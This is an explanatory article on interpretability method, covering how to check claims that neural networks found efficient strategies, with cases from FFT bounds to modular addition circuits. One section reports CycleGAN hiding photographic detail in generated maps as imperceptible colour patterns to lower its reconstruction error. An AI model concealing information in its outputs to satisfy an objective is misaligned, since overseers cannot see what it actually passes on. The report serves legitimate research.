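# Do neural networks discover unexpected efficient strategies, and how can real structure be told from artefacts of the plot?

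## What is claimed when a network is said to have discovered a strategy

An artificial neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large collection of adjustable numbers, called weights. People choose the task, the data and the architecture (how many parts the network has and how they connect), but they do not set the weights by hand. Training starts the weights at random values and then changes them a little at a time to reduce the network's error on example data. A trained network can therefore do its task very well while the people who trained it have little idea how. Interpretability researchers try to find out by examining the numbers inside the network.

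Researchers often report that a network has found a strategy nobody gave it, such as placing numbers around a circle or gathering its internal vectors around a few fixed points. Some of these reports have held up under thorough checking. Others rest mainly on a two-dimensional plot, which can look much the same whether or not the strategy exists. The reports are also hard to assess because saying that a network "discovered" a strategy involves several separate claims.

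### From an input to an activation vector

A network processes its input in layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results, adds a constant (its bias) and passes the sum through a fixed function, the activation function. One popular choice, the ReLU, turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the others unchanged. For the input (2, 1), a neuron with weights 0.5 and −3 and a bias of 1 computes 1 − 3 + 1 = −1, so the ReLU outputs 0. A second neuron with weights 1 and 1 and no bias outputs 3. If the layer has only these two neurons, the list of their outputs, (0, 3), is its activation vector for this input.

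The next layer takes (0, 3) as its own input, and so on to the end. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, write the whole process as

$$a^{(0)} = x, \qquad a^{(l)} = f^{(l)}(a^{(l-1)}) \quad \text{for } l = 1, \dots, L,$$

where $x$ is the input, $f^{(l)}$ is the computation in layer $l$, and the last vector $a^{(L)}$ is the output. Everything in between is hidden, in the sense that a user never sees it. A hidden layer with 64 neurons turns each input into 64 numbers, which amounts to one point in a 64-dimensional space. A thousand inputs give a thousand points. The way these points encode information about the inputs, including how they lie in space, is the layer's representation.

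In a language model, an activation vector belongs to one layer and one token position, because the model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and holds a separate vector for each. A stack of blocks refines these vectors step by step, and the sequence of states at one token position is called the residual stream (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, *PatchLens*, 2026). Attention heads let a token's vector take in information from other tokens, though in most text generators only from earlier ones.

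### Why the plots have two dimensions

*Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo, 2025) examines language models including LLaMA-7B, in which each of these vectors has 4,096 numbers. Nobody can look at 4,096 dimensions, so researchers compress each vector to two numbers and plot those.

Principal component analysis (PCA) projects data linearly onto the directions in which they vary most. t-SNE is a non-linear method, related to UMAP, that places points so that near neighbours stay near but represents everything else much less accurately. Researchers often combine the two kinds of method. *Spatial Induction Heads* (2026), for instance, uses PCA to reduce 6,400 vectors from 128 numbers each to 50, and then t-SNE to reduce them to two.

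Plotting a network's vectors in two or three dimensions loses much of their information. PCA relies on the assumption that variance indicates meaning, which Ning and colleagues warn can fail. t-SNE and UMAP layouts differ from one run to the next, so the visualisation method *HOLE* (2025) uses PCA to position its points. *Spatial Induction Heads* cautions that clusters in a plot may not reflect the original vectors, and that information may be present even when no clusters appear.

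### Six groups and the word "anchor"

Suppose a researcher trains a toy model, a small network with an artificial task, simple enough for a person to inspect completely. The researcher feeds in a few thousand inputs, records the vectors from the 64-neuron hidden layer, runs t-SNE on them and gets six tight, well-separated groups. The researcher then publishes a paper claiming that the network "discovered cluster anchors". What would have to be true for that claim to be right?

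A cluster anchor is a point around which activation vectors gather and which, according to the claim, the network uses as a reference for later computation. The geometric part of this claim is that there are points $c_1, \dots, c_6$ in the 64-dimensional space such that every hidden vector $h(x)$ lies much closer to one of them than they lie to each other. The functional part is that the output of the later layers depends on which anchor $h(x)$ is near, or on the displacement $h(x) - c_k$ from it. The vectors could cluster tightly without the later layers using the clusters in this way, so tight clustering alone does not make a cluster's centre an anchor.

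*What are you sinking?* (Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri, 2025) studies attention sinks, which are tokens, often the very first in a sequence, that receive 30 to 40% of the attention regardless of their meaning. It argues that sinks are reference points by which other tokens fix their relative positions, that they are not merely an artefact of the architecture, that they emerge very early in training, and that they are optimal solutions to a geometric problem. These reference points are individual tokens, whereas the toy model's would be the centres of groups. The paper formally defines a position as a sink if its attention weight passes a threshold for a large enough share of the other tokens, typically 30 to 50%. This definition measures how concentrated attention is, and calling a sink a "reference point" is an interpretation. The paper also cites the drop in performance when sinks are removed.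 This shows that sinks matter, but it fits other roles equally well, including one the paper mentions, in which sinks stop information from mixing too much between tokens.

### The basic tools

A linear probe is a linear model trained to predict a property from activation vectors. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced the method to study what individual layers contribute. If a probe can recover a fact about the input from the 64 hidden numbers, those numbers encode the fact in an easily readable form.

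Ablation means removing part of the network's computation and measuring what changes. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, say that the usual method is to overwrite activations with zeros, but that using their average over the dataset is slightly better because zero has no special meaning inside a network. Activation patching is more targeted, replacing activations from one input with those from another to see whether the output follows. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, the experimenter runs a model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and saves its internal vectors. The same model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The experimenter then reruns the Colosseum prompt, replacing a single vector with the saved one. If the answer moves to "Paris", that vector contains enough information about the difference between the two prompts to change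 the answer.

A null model is a network or dataset built without the claimed structure. Researchers analyse it exactly as they analyse the original, then compare the results. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "responsive" brain regions using a then-standard analysis. The paper runs a similar test on BERT, a language model, with all its weights set at random. A probe on this random network still had some success at telling favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones.

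The seed is the number that fixes a training run's random choices, such as the starting weights. Runs with other seeds are independent repetitions. Training that produces six groups with one seed might produce five or nine with another.

### Five claims in one plot

The announcement about cluster anchors contains at least these claims:

1. The six groups exist in the full 64-dimensional space.
2. Training produced them.
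3. The network uses them.
4. They save resources compared with a stated alternative.
5. People did not expect them.

A paper can move between these claims within a paragraph. *Understanding Generalization, Robustness, and Interpretability in Low-Capacity Neural Networks* (2025) presents a t-SNE plot from a small network that separates the digits 4 and 9. The plot shows two groups, which the paper takes as confirmation of "a powerful internal representation". It then uses a near-identical plot, made after deleting 95% of the weights, to explain why performance survived the deletion. The conclusion may well be correct, but the paper uses two plots in place of evidence about the full space, about training and about use.

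Whether the groups exist depends on the full vectors, so the grouping has to be measured on them. A common measure, the silhouette score, runs from −1 to 1 and expresses how much closer points lie to their own cluster than to the nearest other one. *Isotropy Cliffs* (2026) reports it alongside t-SNE plots for five language models answering multiple-choice questions. At one layer the scores, computed in all dimensions, lay between −0.02 and 0.04, indicating practically no grouping by answer. One layer later they were substantially higher. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (2025) demonstrates that t-SNE can draw two obvious clusters from data whose points are all nearly the same distance apart, so the toy model's plot needs a similar score to support it.

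Even a good score in 64 dimensions would not show where the groups came from. In *Transformation Laws in Neural Representations*, Sun (2026) tracked the internal vectors of vision networks as an object's colour went once around the colour wheel. The vectors traced a very regular loop, but the measure of regularity was 0.976 in untrained networks and 0.868 in trained ones. The input and the architecture supplied most of the structure, and training disturbed it somewhat. Showing that training produced the six groups requires running the same analysis on the network before training, preferably on several seeds.

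Even if the groups pass that test too, they might still be a by-product that the network does not use. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found that networks can encode linguistic properties of a sentence that their main task does not need. Showing that a network uses a structure requires an intervention. Joshi and colleagues make the general point that correlation alone cannot show what happens when somebody changes something. For the toy model, the experimenter could move a hidden vector from one group to another and check whether the output changes as the anchor story predicts.

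Even when editing a network's activations changes its output, the result needs a control. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) describes a chain of properties that people confuse: present, attributed, perturbable and causally used. Eftekharizadeh planted a misleading hint in multiple-choice questions and tested whether the model's later explanation of its answer drew on the hint. In the most promising case, a direction in the activation space predicted the hint almost perfectly ($R^2$ of 0.95), and editing the activations along it changed the output more than editing them along a matched random direction did. But a direction fitted by the same procedure with scrambled hint labels reproduced 61 to 76% of the effect, so most of the apparent use of the hint was a generic effect of this kind of edit.

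An intervention can also succeed through a route the unmodified network does not use. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) constructs an example in which a researcher reads a signal from a coordinate with no connection to the output, but changes the output through a different coordinate that is normally dormant. Conversely, patching one site at a time can miss effects that require two sites together. In 171 of 185 runs on three language models, *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) found the predicted interaction between two sites over ten times more visible when researchers changed both at once.

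A plot can also leave out structure that matters. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that learned two yes-or-no classifications perfectly, one easy and one hard. The easy one accounted for over 50% of the variance in the last hidden layer and the hard one for about 5%. A PCA plot showed clear clusters for the easy classification and no visible sign of the hard one, though the network needed both equally.

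A network can depend on a structure that is inefficient. In *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions*, Bird (2025) trained autoencoders, networks that reproduce their own input after passing it through hidden layers. The hidden vectors tended to clump when the activation function acted on each neuron separately, as ordinary ones do, but stayed spread out when it treated all directions in the space alike. The later layers had to use the clumped vectors, even though preliminary results linked clumping to larger reconstruction errors.

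A claim that a strategy is efficient needs to name a resource (neurons, weights, or error at a fixed size) and an alternative that uses more of it. Even then, the comparison can be wrong. One toy model seemed to compute 100 ReLU functions with 50 neurons, with a lower error than a network that handled only 50 of them could reach. Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, found that the set-up had accidentally mixed the inputs into the correct answers, and that the advantage disappeared when they removed the mixing. *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) changed the error measure and obtained a network that probably does compute more functions than it has neurons.

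The remaining part of the claim is surprise, which depends on what people expected. An efficient solution can be exactly what standard theory predicts. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), by Elhage, Hume and colleagues, describes a purely linear network that had to represent many features in a few dimensions. It kept the most important features and dropped the rest, as theory predicts. The paper states this expectation and uses the linear network as a comparison. Adding a ReLU to the output and making each feature rarely active let the network represent more features than it had dimensions. Readers can see what was expected and how the result differed. A claim of surprise in the six-groups paper would need similar support, ideally a prediction made before the plot existed.

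### Other ways to get six groups

Several other explanations fit the toy model's plot as well as anchors do. More than one could hold at the same time.

- t-SNE made the groups, or made loose ones look tight.
- The task has six labels. Classifiers that train for long enough tend to pull all examples of a class towards a single point in the last hidden layer, a pattern that *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020) documents.
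- The inputs come in six kinds. In *Non-linear mechanical field reconstruction* (2026), the 64-number hidden states of a network for simulating materials form four clear clusters, and each one corresponds to a change of direction in the strain that the simulation applied.
- The activation function favours certain directions, as in Bird's autoencoders, and the vectors clump around those whatever the task.
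- The training objective makes grouping unavoidable. *Gradient Descent as Implicit EM in Distance-Based Neural Models* (2025) argues that soft clustering and the formation of prototypes follow necessarily from the geometry of common objectives.
- The groups were already there before training, as Sun's colour loops were.
- They belong to one seed, or to the one layer and the one set of inputs that the author chose to plot.
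- The groups are real and training made them, but the later layers work from some quieter signal in the same 64 numbers.

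## Unexpected efficient strategies that have been confirmed

A model sometimes outputs its strategy as an algorithm that people can check line by line. Researchers can then prove that the algorithm works and how many steps it takes, without needing a plot or a probe. Strategies that stay inside a network are harder to confirm, because researchers have to infer them from measurements and from the effects of intervening on the network.

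### Fourier transforms in fewer than n log n steps

The discrete Fourier transform turns a list of $n$ numbers, such as samples of a sound, into $n$ new numbers that give the strength of each frequency in it. Yao and Liu (2026), in *A Numerical Refinement of an Exact Discrete Fourier Transform Bound*, write output number $j$ as

$$y_j = \sum_{k=0}^{n-1} \zeta^{jk} x_k, \qquad \zeta = e^{2\pi i/n}.$$

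Let one operation mean forming a weighted sum of two numbers already at hand. Computed straight from the formula, each output costs $n-1$ operations, so a list of eight numbers costs 56. The fast Fourier transform (FFT), which Cooley and Tukey published in 1965, needs 24. It transforms the even-numbered and odd-numbered entries separately, giving two half-length lists $E$ and $O$, and then merges them:

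$$y_j = E_j + \zeta^j O_j, \qquad y_{j+n/2} = E_j - \zeta^j O_j.$$

Each entry of $E$ and $O$ is used in two outputs, so the merge takes only $n$ operations. The algorithm splits the halves in the same way until single numbers remain. This takes $\log_2 n$ rounds, so the total is $n \log_2 n$ operations.

For sixty years nobody knew whether the number of operations needed to compute a discrete Fourier transform could grow more slowly than $n \log n$. Maier (2026), in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*, points out that the existing proofs of optimality all restricted the algorithm in some way. A 1973 proof, for example, applied only to algorithms with no constants larger than one in absolute value.

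In early October 2026 OpenAI released an algorithm whose cost grows as $n(\log n)^{1-\varepsilon}$, with $\varepsilon = 10^{-13}$ according to Cook (2026), in *Faster Fourier Transform*. An unreleased internal model wrote it, as the catalogue *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) records. Other people soon enlarged the saving, and Yao and Liu, working with OpenAI's Codex, brought the exponent of the logarithm down to about 0.99698. Then on 24 November OpenAI released a nearly exact answer. For some positive constant $c$, and for every $\varepsilon > 0$ with a suitable constant $C_\varepsilon$,

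$$c\,n\sqrt{\log n} \;\le\; \text{operations needed} \;\le\; C_\varepsilon\, n(\log n)^{1/2+\varepsilon}.$$

The table below gives the value of each formula for a list of $2^{20}$ numbers, about a million, with all constants set to one and the small $\varepsilon$ in the last row ignored. The true constants of the newer algorithms could be far larger.

| Method | Growth | Operations for $2^{20}$ numbers |
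|---|---|---|
| Direct formula | $n^2$ | 1.1 trillion |
| FFT, 1965 | $n \log n$ | 21.0 million |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | $n(\log n)^{1-10^{-13}}$ | 21.0 million |
| Yao and Liu, November 2026 | $n(\log n)^{0.99698}$ | 20.8 million |
| OpenAI, November 2026 | about $n\sqrt{\log n}$ | 4.7 million |

The November algorithm starts from a relative of the Fourier transform that uses only plus and minus signs, and it doesn't rely on the FFT's repeated halving. Maier explains that it processes many inputs together and shifts their signs so that a polynomial of fairly low degree gives the exact result at almost every position. The algorithm corrects the few exceptions, which are known in advance, by interpolation.

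The case is convincing because both bounds have proofs in Lean, a language in which a small program checks every step. Within a day, a blogger who writes as Ikesan rebuilt the November proof on an Apple computer in about four hours. Ikesan also submitted a deliberately altered theorem, with an exponent of 1/3, and the checker rejected it.

The alternative here is the FFT, and the resource is the number of arithmetic operations, not running time. OpenAI's November count leaves out preparing constants and moving data through memory, and memory access dominates the running time of real FFT programs. Maier estimates that even a perfect implementation could save at most a factor of four to five on a million samples. Yao and Liu use a stricter count that includes preparation and array handling, but their saving at this size is under 1%, before constants. Cook judges that the October result has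 no practical value for now.

The result still surprised experts. Cook called it amazing, because $n \log n$ had seemed to be the best possible, as it provably is for sorting algorithms. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Aaronson dates the $n \log n$ barrier to the 1960s. A companion result, which brought integer multiplication below $n \log n$ too, drew the strongest reaction. David Harvey had helped design the previous record-holder, whose running time most specialists believed to be optimal. In *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm* (2026), he writes that, unlike this result, most of OpenAI's others "were at least supposed to be true."

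Harvey also disagrees with commentators who find the tiny exponent unimpressive. A famous 2007 improvement to multiplication gained less than a factor of $\log\log n$, and later ones gained much less. Any fixed positive power of $\log n$, however small, eventually outgrows $\log\log n$.

None of these proofs shows what went on inside the model that found the algorithms. People can also confirm a written strategy well before they understand it. After two weeks of hard work, for example, Harvey had understood only a small fraction of the multiplication paper. But when researchers infer a strategy from a network's internals, they need a fairly exact description of it before they can test it.

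### Simulating a machine in fewer layers than steps

A finite automaton is a machine with a limited number of states, and each input symbol moves it from one state to another. Tracking shuffled cups is an example. Suppose three cups stand in the order ABC, and somebody swaps the first two, then the last two, then repeats both swaps. Following the cups one swap at a time takes four steps, each depending on the one before, and gives BAC, BCA, CBA and CAB.

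A transformer, the architecture behind most language models, has a fixed number of layers and no loop within a single pass. If it needed a separate layer for each swap, it could not handle a shuffle with more swaps than layers.

A network can avoid this by grouping moves before working out where the cups are. The first two swaps together send the first cup to the end and shift the others one place to the left. The last two swaps do the same. A network can work out both pairs in one round and combine them in a second, giving two left shifts that turn ABC into CAB. Each round halves the number of moves left to combine, so 100 moves need only seven rounds.

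Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, proved that a transformer can simulate any finite automaton for $T$ steps with a number of layers that grows only as $\log T$. For many automata, a constant number of layers is enough. To find whether a sequence contains an odd number of 1s, for instance, a network can count them all at once and then check whether the count is odd. Liu and colleagues call these constant-depth solutions "surprisingly common". Compared with step-by-step simulation, they reduce depth, the number of layers that must run one after another. When Liu and colleagues trained transformers on a range of automata, ordinary training found accurate shallow solutions.

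An accurate shallow network might not be using the method in the proof. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) tested this in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, using language models trained to give the final order of a few objects after a series of rearrangements. They predicted what probes and activation patching would show under several candidate algorithms. If a model processed the rearrangements one at a time, information about the current order should advance through the sequence at a steady rate from layer to layer. If it combined them in groups, the number of consecutive rearrangements summarised at one position should grow exponentially with depth, and the results fitted this prediction.

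Some of the models also used parity, meaning whether the total number of swaps is odd or even. An even number of swaps can turn ABC only into ABC, BCA or CAB, so parity alone rules out three of the six possible orders. These models computed parity early and used grouping to choose among the remaining orders. Models that relied on grouping alone tended to learn faster and generalise better, and a suitable preliminary task could steer training towards either method.

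Liu and colleagues call any solution with fewer layers than steps a "shortcut". A shortcut can be exactly right for every input up to length $T$ but may fail on longer ones. Seven rounds of pairing cover at most 128 moves, while a machine with a loop can continue indefinitely. In the odd-or-even task, the limit can come from the training data instead. A network that counts the 1s and learns which counts are odd isn't trained on a count of 60 if no training sequence had more than 40. Liu and colleagues found that their networks were brittle in this way when the sequences became longer or the proportion of 1s changed. Perfect accuracy on inputs like the training data therefore can't distinguish a general method from one that works only within a range, so a claim of generality needs tests outside that range.

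### A hidden signal in generated maps

CycleGAN translates between two kinds of image without training on matched examples. In one application, a first network turns aerial photographs into street maps and a second turns the maps back into photographs. Training penalises maps that look unlike real ones, and it penalises both networks when the final photograph differs from the original.

*CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* (Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler, 2017) describes a network that reconstructed photographs from street maps and restored detail that nobody could see in the map, such as small dark marks on a roof. A street map leaves out most of what a photograph shows, so the network would be expected to invent plausible detail instead. The network that made the map had encoded the missing information in it as faint, fine-grained variation in colour.

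Raising the local contrast of a map revealed a faint pattern. The pattern could have been meaningless residue, so the researchers tested it by adding a little noise to the map. The noise hardly changed how the map looked to a human, but it spoiled the reconstruction. They also altered an unrelated map almost imperceptibly so that the second network turned it into a photograph of their choice. This showed that the second network took the detail in its reconstructions from the faint pattern.

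Hiding a signal in the map lowers the reconstruction error with the same number of pixels and no obvious loss of realism. Chu and colleagues described the behaviour as intriguing, but in hindsight it is unsurprising, because the training objective rewarded recovery of the photograph and didn't rule out a hidden signal. The strategy doesn't generalise as a way of turning maps into photographs, because a map drawn by people contains no such signal and the second network can't otherwise recover what the map leaves out.

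### How a language model counts characters

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) describes a much more detailed case, in which Anthropic's commercial language model Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts where lines end in text with a fixed maximum line width. Source code, emails and court rulings are often formatted this way, so a model that predicts the next token has to predict the line breaks too. The model receives only token numbers, which don't specify how many characters each token contains. The researchers wrapped ordinary prose to widths between 15 and 150 characters, and by the third line the model was predicting line breaks in the right places with high probability.

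Whether to break a line depends on the number of characters already on it, $i$, the line width, $k$, and the length of the next word, $w$. The line should break when $w > k - i$. In the paper's main example, the width is 50 and the line already has 42 characters, which leaves eight. The expected next word, "aluminum", needs ten with its space and full stop, so the model predicts a line break.

To see how the model represents $i$, Gurnee and colleagues averaged its internal vectors at an early layer separately for each count from 1 to 150. Six principal components captured 95% of the variance in these averages. Within those six dimensions, the averages lie along a single twisting curve, which looks something like a helix in the first three. A linear probe could read the count with an $R^2$ of 0.985 despite this curvature, so its high score doesn't show that the model keeps the count on a straight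 line. The averages also make the representation look more exact than it is, since probes trained to predict the count for individual tokens were typically off by about five characters.

A curve winding through six dimensions separates the counts while keeping all the vectors at a similar length. On a straight line, each count would have to be far enough from the next to stand out from the noise, so fitting 150 counts would make the largest vectors enormous. Transformers also repeatedly rescale their vectors, which would undo much of the benefit of this spacing. Giving each count its own dimension would use up 150 dimensions, and the model would cope badly with uncertain counts.

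The bends follow from squeezing the counts into so few dimensions. Suppose that two counts $d$ apart should have a similarity $f(d)$, high for near neighbours and zero for the rest. To simplify the mathematics, Gurnee and colleagues join $n$ counts into a circle. With $n$ dimensions the desired pattern is achievable exactly. With five, the best approximation keeps only a constant and the two slowest waves in $f$:

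$$\tilde f(d) = a_0 + a_1 \cos\frac{2\pi d}{n} + a_2 \cos\frac{4\pi d}{n}.$$

A small number of waves cannot add up to a narrow peak with a flat curve on either side. Instead the curve ripples, with similarity falling below zero at moderate distances and then rising again. The vectors in Haiku show this pattern. The same pattern appeared in a simulation where 100 points on a six-dimensional sphere attracted their neighbours and repelled the rest.

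Gurnee and colleagues call this arrangement optimal, which is fair relative to these simple models, but they did not train a comparison network restricted to one dimension or to 150. The ripples alone are also weak evidence that the model uses the curve, because smooth similarities tend to produce ripples whenever they are compressed.

The stronger evidence begins with the way the model compares the count with the line width. An attention head takes a dot product between a vector computed from the current token and one computed from each earlier token, and a large product means that more information flows from that earlier token. The line width is represented at the newline tokens. In a simplified two-dimensional version, count $i$ sits on a circle at angle $\theta i$ and width $k$ at angle $\theta k$. If the head's weights turn the count by a further $\theta\varepsilon$, the dot product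 is

$$\cos\big(\theta(k - i - \varepsilon)\big).$$

Over a suitable range, this is largest when $k - i = \varepsilon$, meaning exactly $\varepsilon$ characters remain, whatever the line width. If both quantities lay on straight lines, the head could do little more than multiply them, and that product keeps growing with the count, with no peak near the boundary. Rotations also feature in explanations of how networks learn modular addition.

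Haiku has heads that do this in more dimensions. When the researchers passed the vectors for count and width through the weights of one such "boundary head", using a random head from the same layer for comparison, each count lined up with a width slightly greater than itself. One head alone leaves ambiguities, since the first one they describe gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters. The model sums the outputs of about three heads with different offsets, which separates the whole range. After finding one boundary head, the researchers correctly predicted there had to be others.

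Several heads also compute the character count together. In the first layer, each head attends to the last newline for a certain number of tokens, then spreads its attention over recent tokens. This lets it estimate the number of tokens in the line. It in effect multiplies that number by an average length of about four characters and corrects for unusually long or short tokens. Five of these heads together predict the count with an $R^2$ of 0.93, and eleven heads across two layers reach 0.97.

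In the model's late layers, the number of characters left on the line and the length of the next word vary along almost perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't. On real text, this boundary scored a true line-break position above an ordinary position about 91% of the time. Some of the errors occurred because the model predicted a different next word.

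These findings describe a mechanism that could work. To test whether the model depends on it, Gurnee and colleagues first deleted the directions that carry the count and compared the damage with that from deleting the same number of random directions. Deleting the count directions had a large effect only where the next token was a newline. Random directions are a lenient control because they usually contain far less of the variation in the vectors. The concentration of the effect at newlines is more persuasive, because general damage would also have worsened the model's predictions of ordinary words.

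They also changed the count without deleting it. In the "aluminum" example they replaced an activation vector $a$ with

$$a' = a - \mu_{42} + \mu_c,$$

where $\mu_c$ is the average vector for count $c$. They did this in three adjacent early layers for the last two tokens, and set the count at the earlier token six characters lower so that the two stayed consistent. Replacing only the six-dimensional part was enough to change whether the model broke the line. A similar substitution in the directions for remaining characters let them adjust the prediction as well. These experiments test the proposed meaning of the directions much more closely than deletion does, because the researchers chose a particular false count and checked the resulting decision.

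The mechanism was partly unexpected. The researchers first looked for the count with one-dimensional probes and made little progress. They also hadn't expected the model to represent line width only at newlines. They then found the curve by breaking the model's activity into millions of simpler components, called features, and ten of these responded to overlapping ranges of the count. The ripples were less surprising, because Chris Olah, a co-author, had predicted similar ones earlier and other researchers had seen them in a vision model and in GPT-2.

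The boundary heads use the same rotation for many line widths, so the method is more general than a separate rule for each width. It can still fail on unusual text. Some of the counting heads, which normally attend from one newline to the previous one, also attended to the string "@@" in records of code changes, where it marks a place a count might sensibly restart. When the researchers inserted "@@" into the "aluminum" example, keeping the line the same length, the heads attended to it and the prediction of a line break was disrupted. Most of the 180 two-character strings they tried had only a moderate effect. The few that seriously disrupted the prediction were mostly code symbols or delimiters, and strings that drew more attention from the counting heads tended to disrupt it more.

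The effect also appeared when the researchers asked the model directly which of two pieces of text was shorter. When they inserted "@@" in one of them, the model switched its answer to the other if the text after the "@@" was the longer of the two, as expected if the model had started counting from there.

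## Modular addition and its successive explanations

Modular addition is addition that wraps round at a fixed number $n$, as hours do on a clock face. With $n = 12$, 10 + 3 gives 1. The task has only $n^2$ possible pairs of inputs, so researchers can test a network on all of them, and it has become a standard test case for working out what a network has learned. Since 2023 researchers have broadly agreed that networks solve it by turning numbers into angles, but they have changed their minds more than once about what the networks do with the angles.

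The networks are small. A typical one looks up a learned vector, called an embedding, for each of the two numbers, passes these vectors through attention and a layer of ReLU neurons, and outputs a score, or logit, for every candidate answer $c$. Its answer is the candidate with the highest logit. The numbers enter as arbitrary labels, so the input contains no information that 3 follows 2.

### Numbers as angles

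A network can place the number $a$ on a circle at the angle

$$\theta_a = \frac{2\pi f a}{n}, \qquad E_a = (\cos\theta_a, \sin\theta_a),$$

where the frequency $f$ is a whole number and $E_a$ gives the coordinates of the point. With $n = 12$ and $f = 1$ this is a clock face, with 30° between neighbouring numbers. With $f = 5$ each number lies 150° beyond the one before. All twelve still have their own places, but neighbours are far apart. With $f = 4$ the step is 120°, which leaves only three places, and 0, 3, 6 and 9 share one of them. This circle records only the remainder after division by 3. Mathematicians call a set such as {0, 3, 6, 9}, or its shifted copy {1, 4, 7, 10}, a coset.

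### The clock: adding angles

To work out 10 + 3 with $f = 1$, put 10 at 300° and 3 at 90°. The angles add up to 390°, which is the same as 30°, the place of 1. A network has no built-in way of adding angles, but it can get the coordinates of the answer by multiplying the coordinates of the inputs:

$$\cos(\theta_a+\theta_b) = \cos\theta_a\cos\theta_b - \sin\theta_a\sin\theta_b,$$
$$\sin(\theta_a+\theta_b) = \sin\theta_a\cos\theta_b + \cos\theta_a\sin\theta_b.$$

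Here $E_{10} = (0.5, -0.87)$ and $E_3 = (0, 1)$, so the result is $(0.87, 0.5)$, the point at 30°. The last layer compares this point with the place of each candidate, which gives the logit

$$\cos(\theta_a + \theta_b - \theta_c).$$

The right answer, 1, scores 1. Its neighbours 0 and 2 score 0.87, so a little noise could change the outcome. Adding the scores from a second circle with $f = 5$ gives the right answer a total of 2 and the best wrong answers only 1.

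### The pizza: adding positions

A network can also add the two vectors as they stand. The sum is

$$E_a + E_b = 2\cos\!\left(\frac{\theta_a-\theta_b}{2}\right)\left(\cos\frac{\theta_a+\theta_b}{2},\ \sin\frac{\theta_a+\theta_b}{2}\right),$$

a unit vector at the mean of the two angles, stretched or shrunk by a factor that depends on how far apart they are. For 10 and 3 the sum is $(0.5, 0.13)$, which points at 15°. The mean angle is actually 195°, but the factor in front is −0.52, and the minus sign turns the vector round. Doubling either 15° or 195° gives 30°, so the network needs to double the angle in a way that ignores the sign.

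Absolute values do this, and two ReLUs make an absolute value, since $|x| = \text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x)$. The useful fact is that $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ is close to $\cos 2t$. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, build a small worked circuit from it. Given 10 and 3, their circuit produces the point $(0.18, 0.09)$, at about 27°, which is nearer to the place of 1 than to any other. The logit is approximately

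$$\left|\cos\frac{\theta_a-\theta_b}{2}\right|\cos(\theta_a+\theta_b-\theta_c).$$

This is the clock's formula multiplied by a factor between 0 and 1. The name "pizza" comes from how the answers divide the inside of the circle into slices, with two opposite slices for each answer.

The factor is zero when the two numbers lie opposite each other. On a clock face, 1 + 7, 2 + 8 and 3 + 9 have different answers, but all three pairs of vectors cancel to the centre. If $n$ is odd, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some nearly are, and these leave a very weak signal.

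Other frequencies make up for most of this because they place different pairs of numbers opposite each other. One of Zhong and colleagues' networks, with $n = 59$, relied mainly on the frequencies 3, 17 and 44. The table gives the size of the factor at each frequency for three gaps between $a$ and $b$.

| Gap between $a$ and $b$ | $f = 3$ | $f = 17$ | $f = 44$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.24 | 0.03 |
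| 10 | 0.03 | 0.93 | 0.13 |
| 26 | 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.34 |

Each of these gaps nearly eliminates the signal from one circle, but at least one other circle still has a usable signal. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in this network's embeddings, the network answered 32.8% of questions correctly. With three circles, it answered 91.4% correctly.

Zhong and colleagues also found three fainter companion circles, each at twice the frequency of a main one. The clock face can illustrate how a companion helps. At $f = 2$, the numbers 1 and 7 both sit at 60°, so their vectors reinforce each other. The opposite direction is 240°, which is the position of 8 on the original face, and 8 is the sum of 1 and 7. The same method gives 10 for 2 + 8. With all six circles, the network was right every time. With only the companions, it was right 16.7% of the time. Zhong and colleagues conjecture that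 the companions formed early in training and later lost most of their role.

### The first account and its ablations

Nanda, Chan and colleagues first proposed the clock explanation, which they called "Fourier multiplication", in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023). They trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs for $n = 113$. The network soon memorised its training pairs but did badly on the others until around its 10,000th pass through the data, when its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking.

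A Fourier transform of the embeddings, taken along the list of numbers, showed appreciable strength at only six of 56 possible frequencies, and the later layers made significant use of five (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). For 433 of the 512 neurons, sines, cosines and products of two of them, all at a single frequency, explained over 85% of the variance in the neuron's output. A sum of five clock formulas, one per frequency, explained 95% of the variance in the logits.

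To check that the network depended on these frequencies, the researchers deleted them from the logits one at a time. Each deletion greatly increased the loss, the measure of error that training minimises. Deleting any other frequency did not raise it, and keeping only the five key frequencies cut it by 70%. The researchers also found ten directions in the neuron layer, a cosine and a sine for each frequency, through which the layer affects the answer. The loss halved when they removed everything outside those directions, and rose to 5.27 when they removed the directions themselves, which is worse than giving all 113 answers equal probability.

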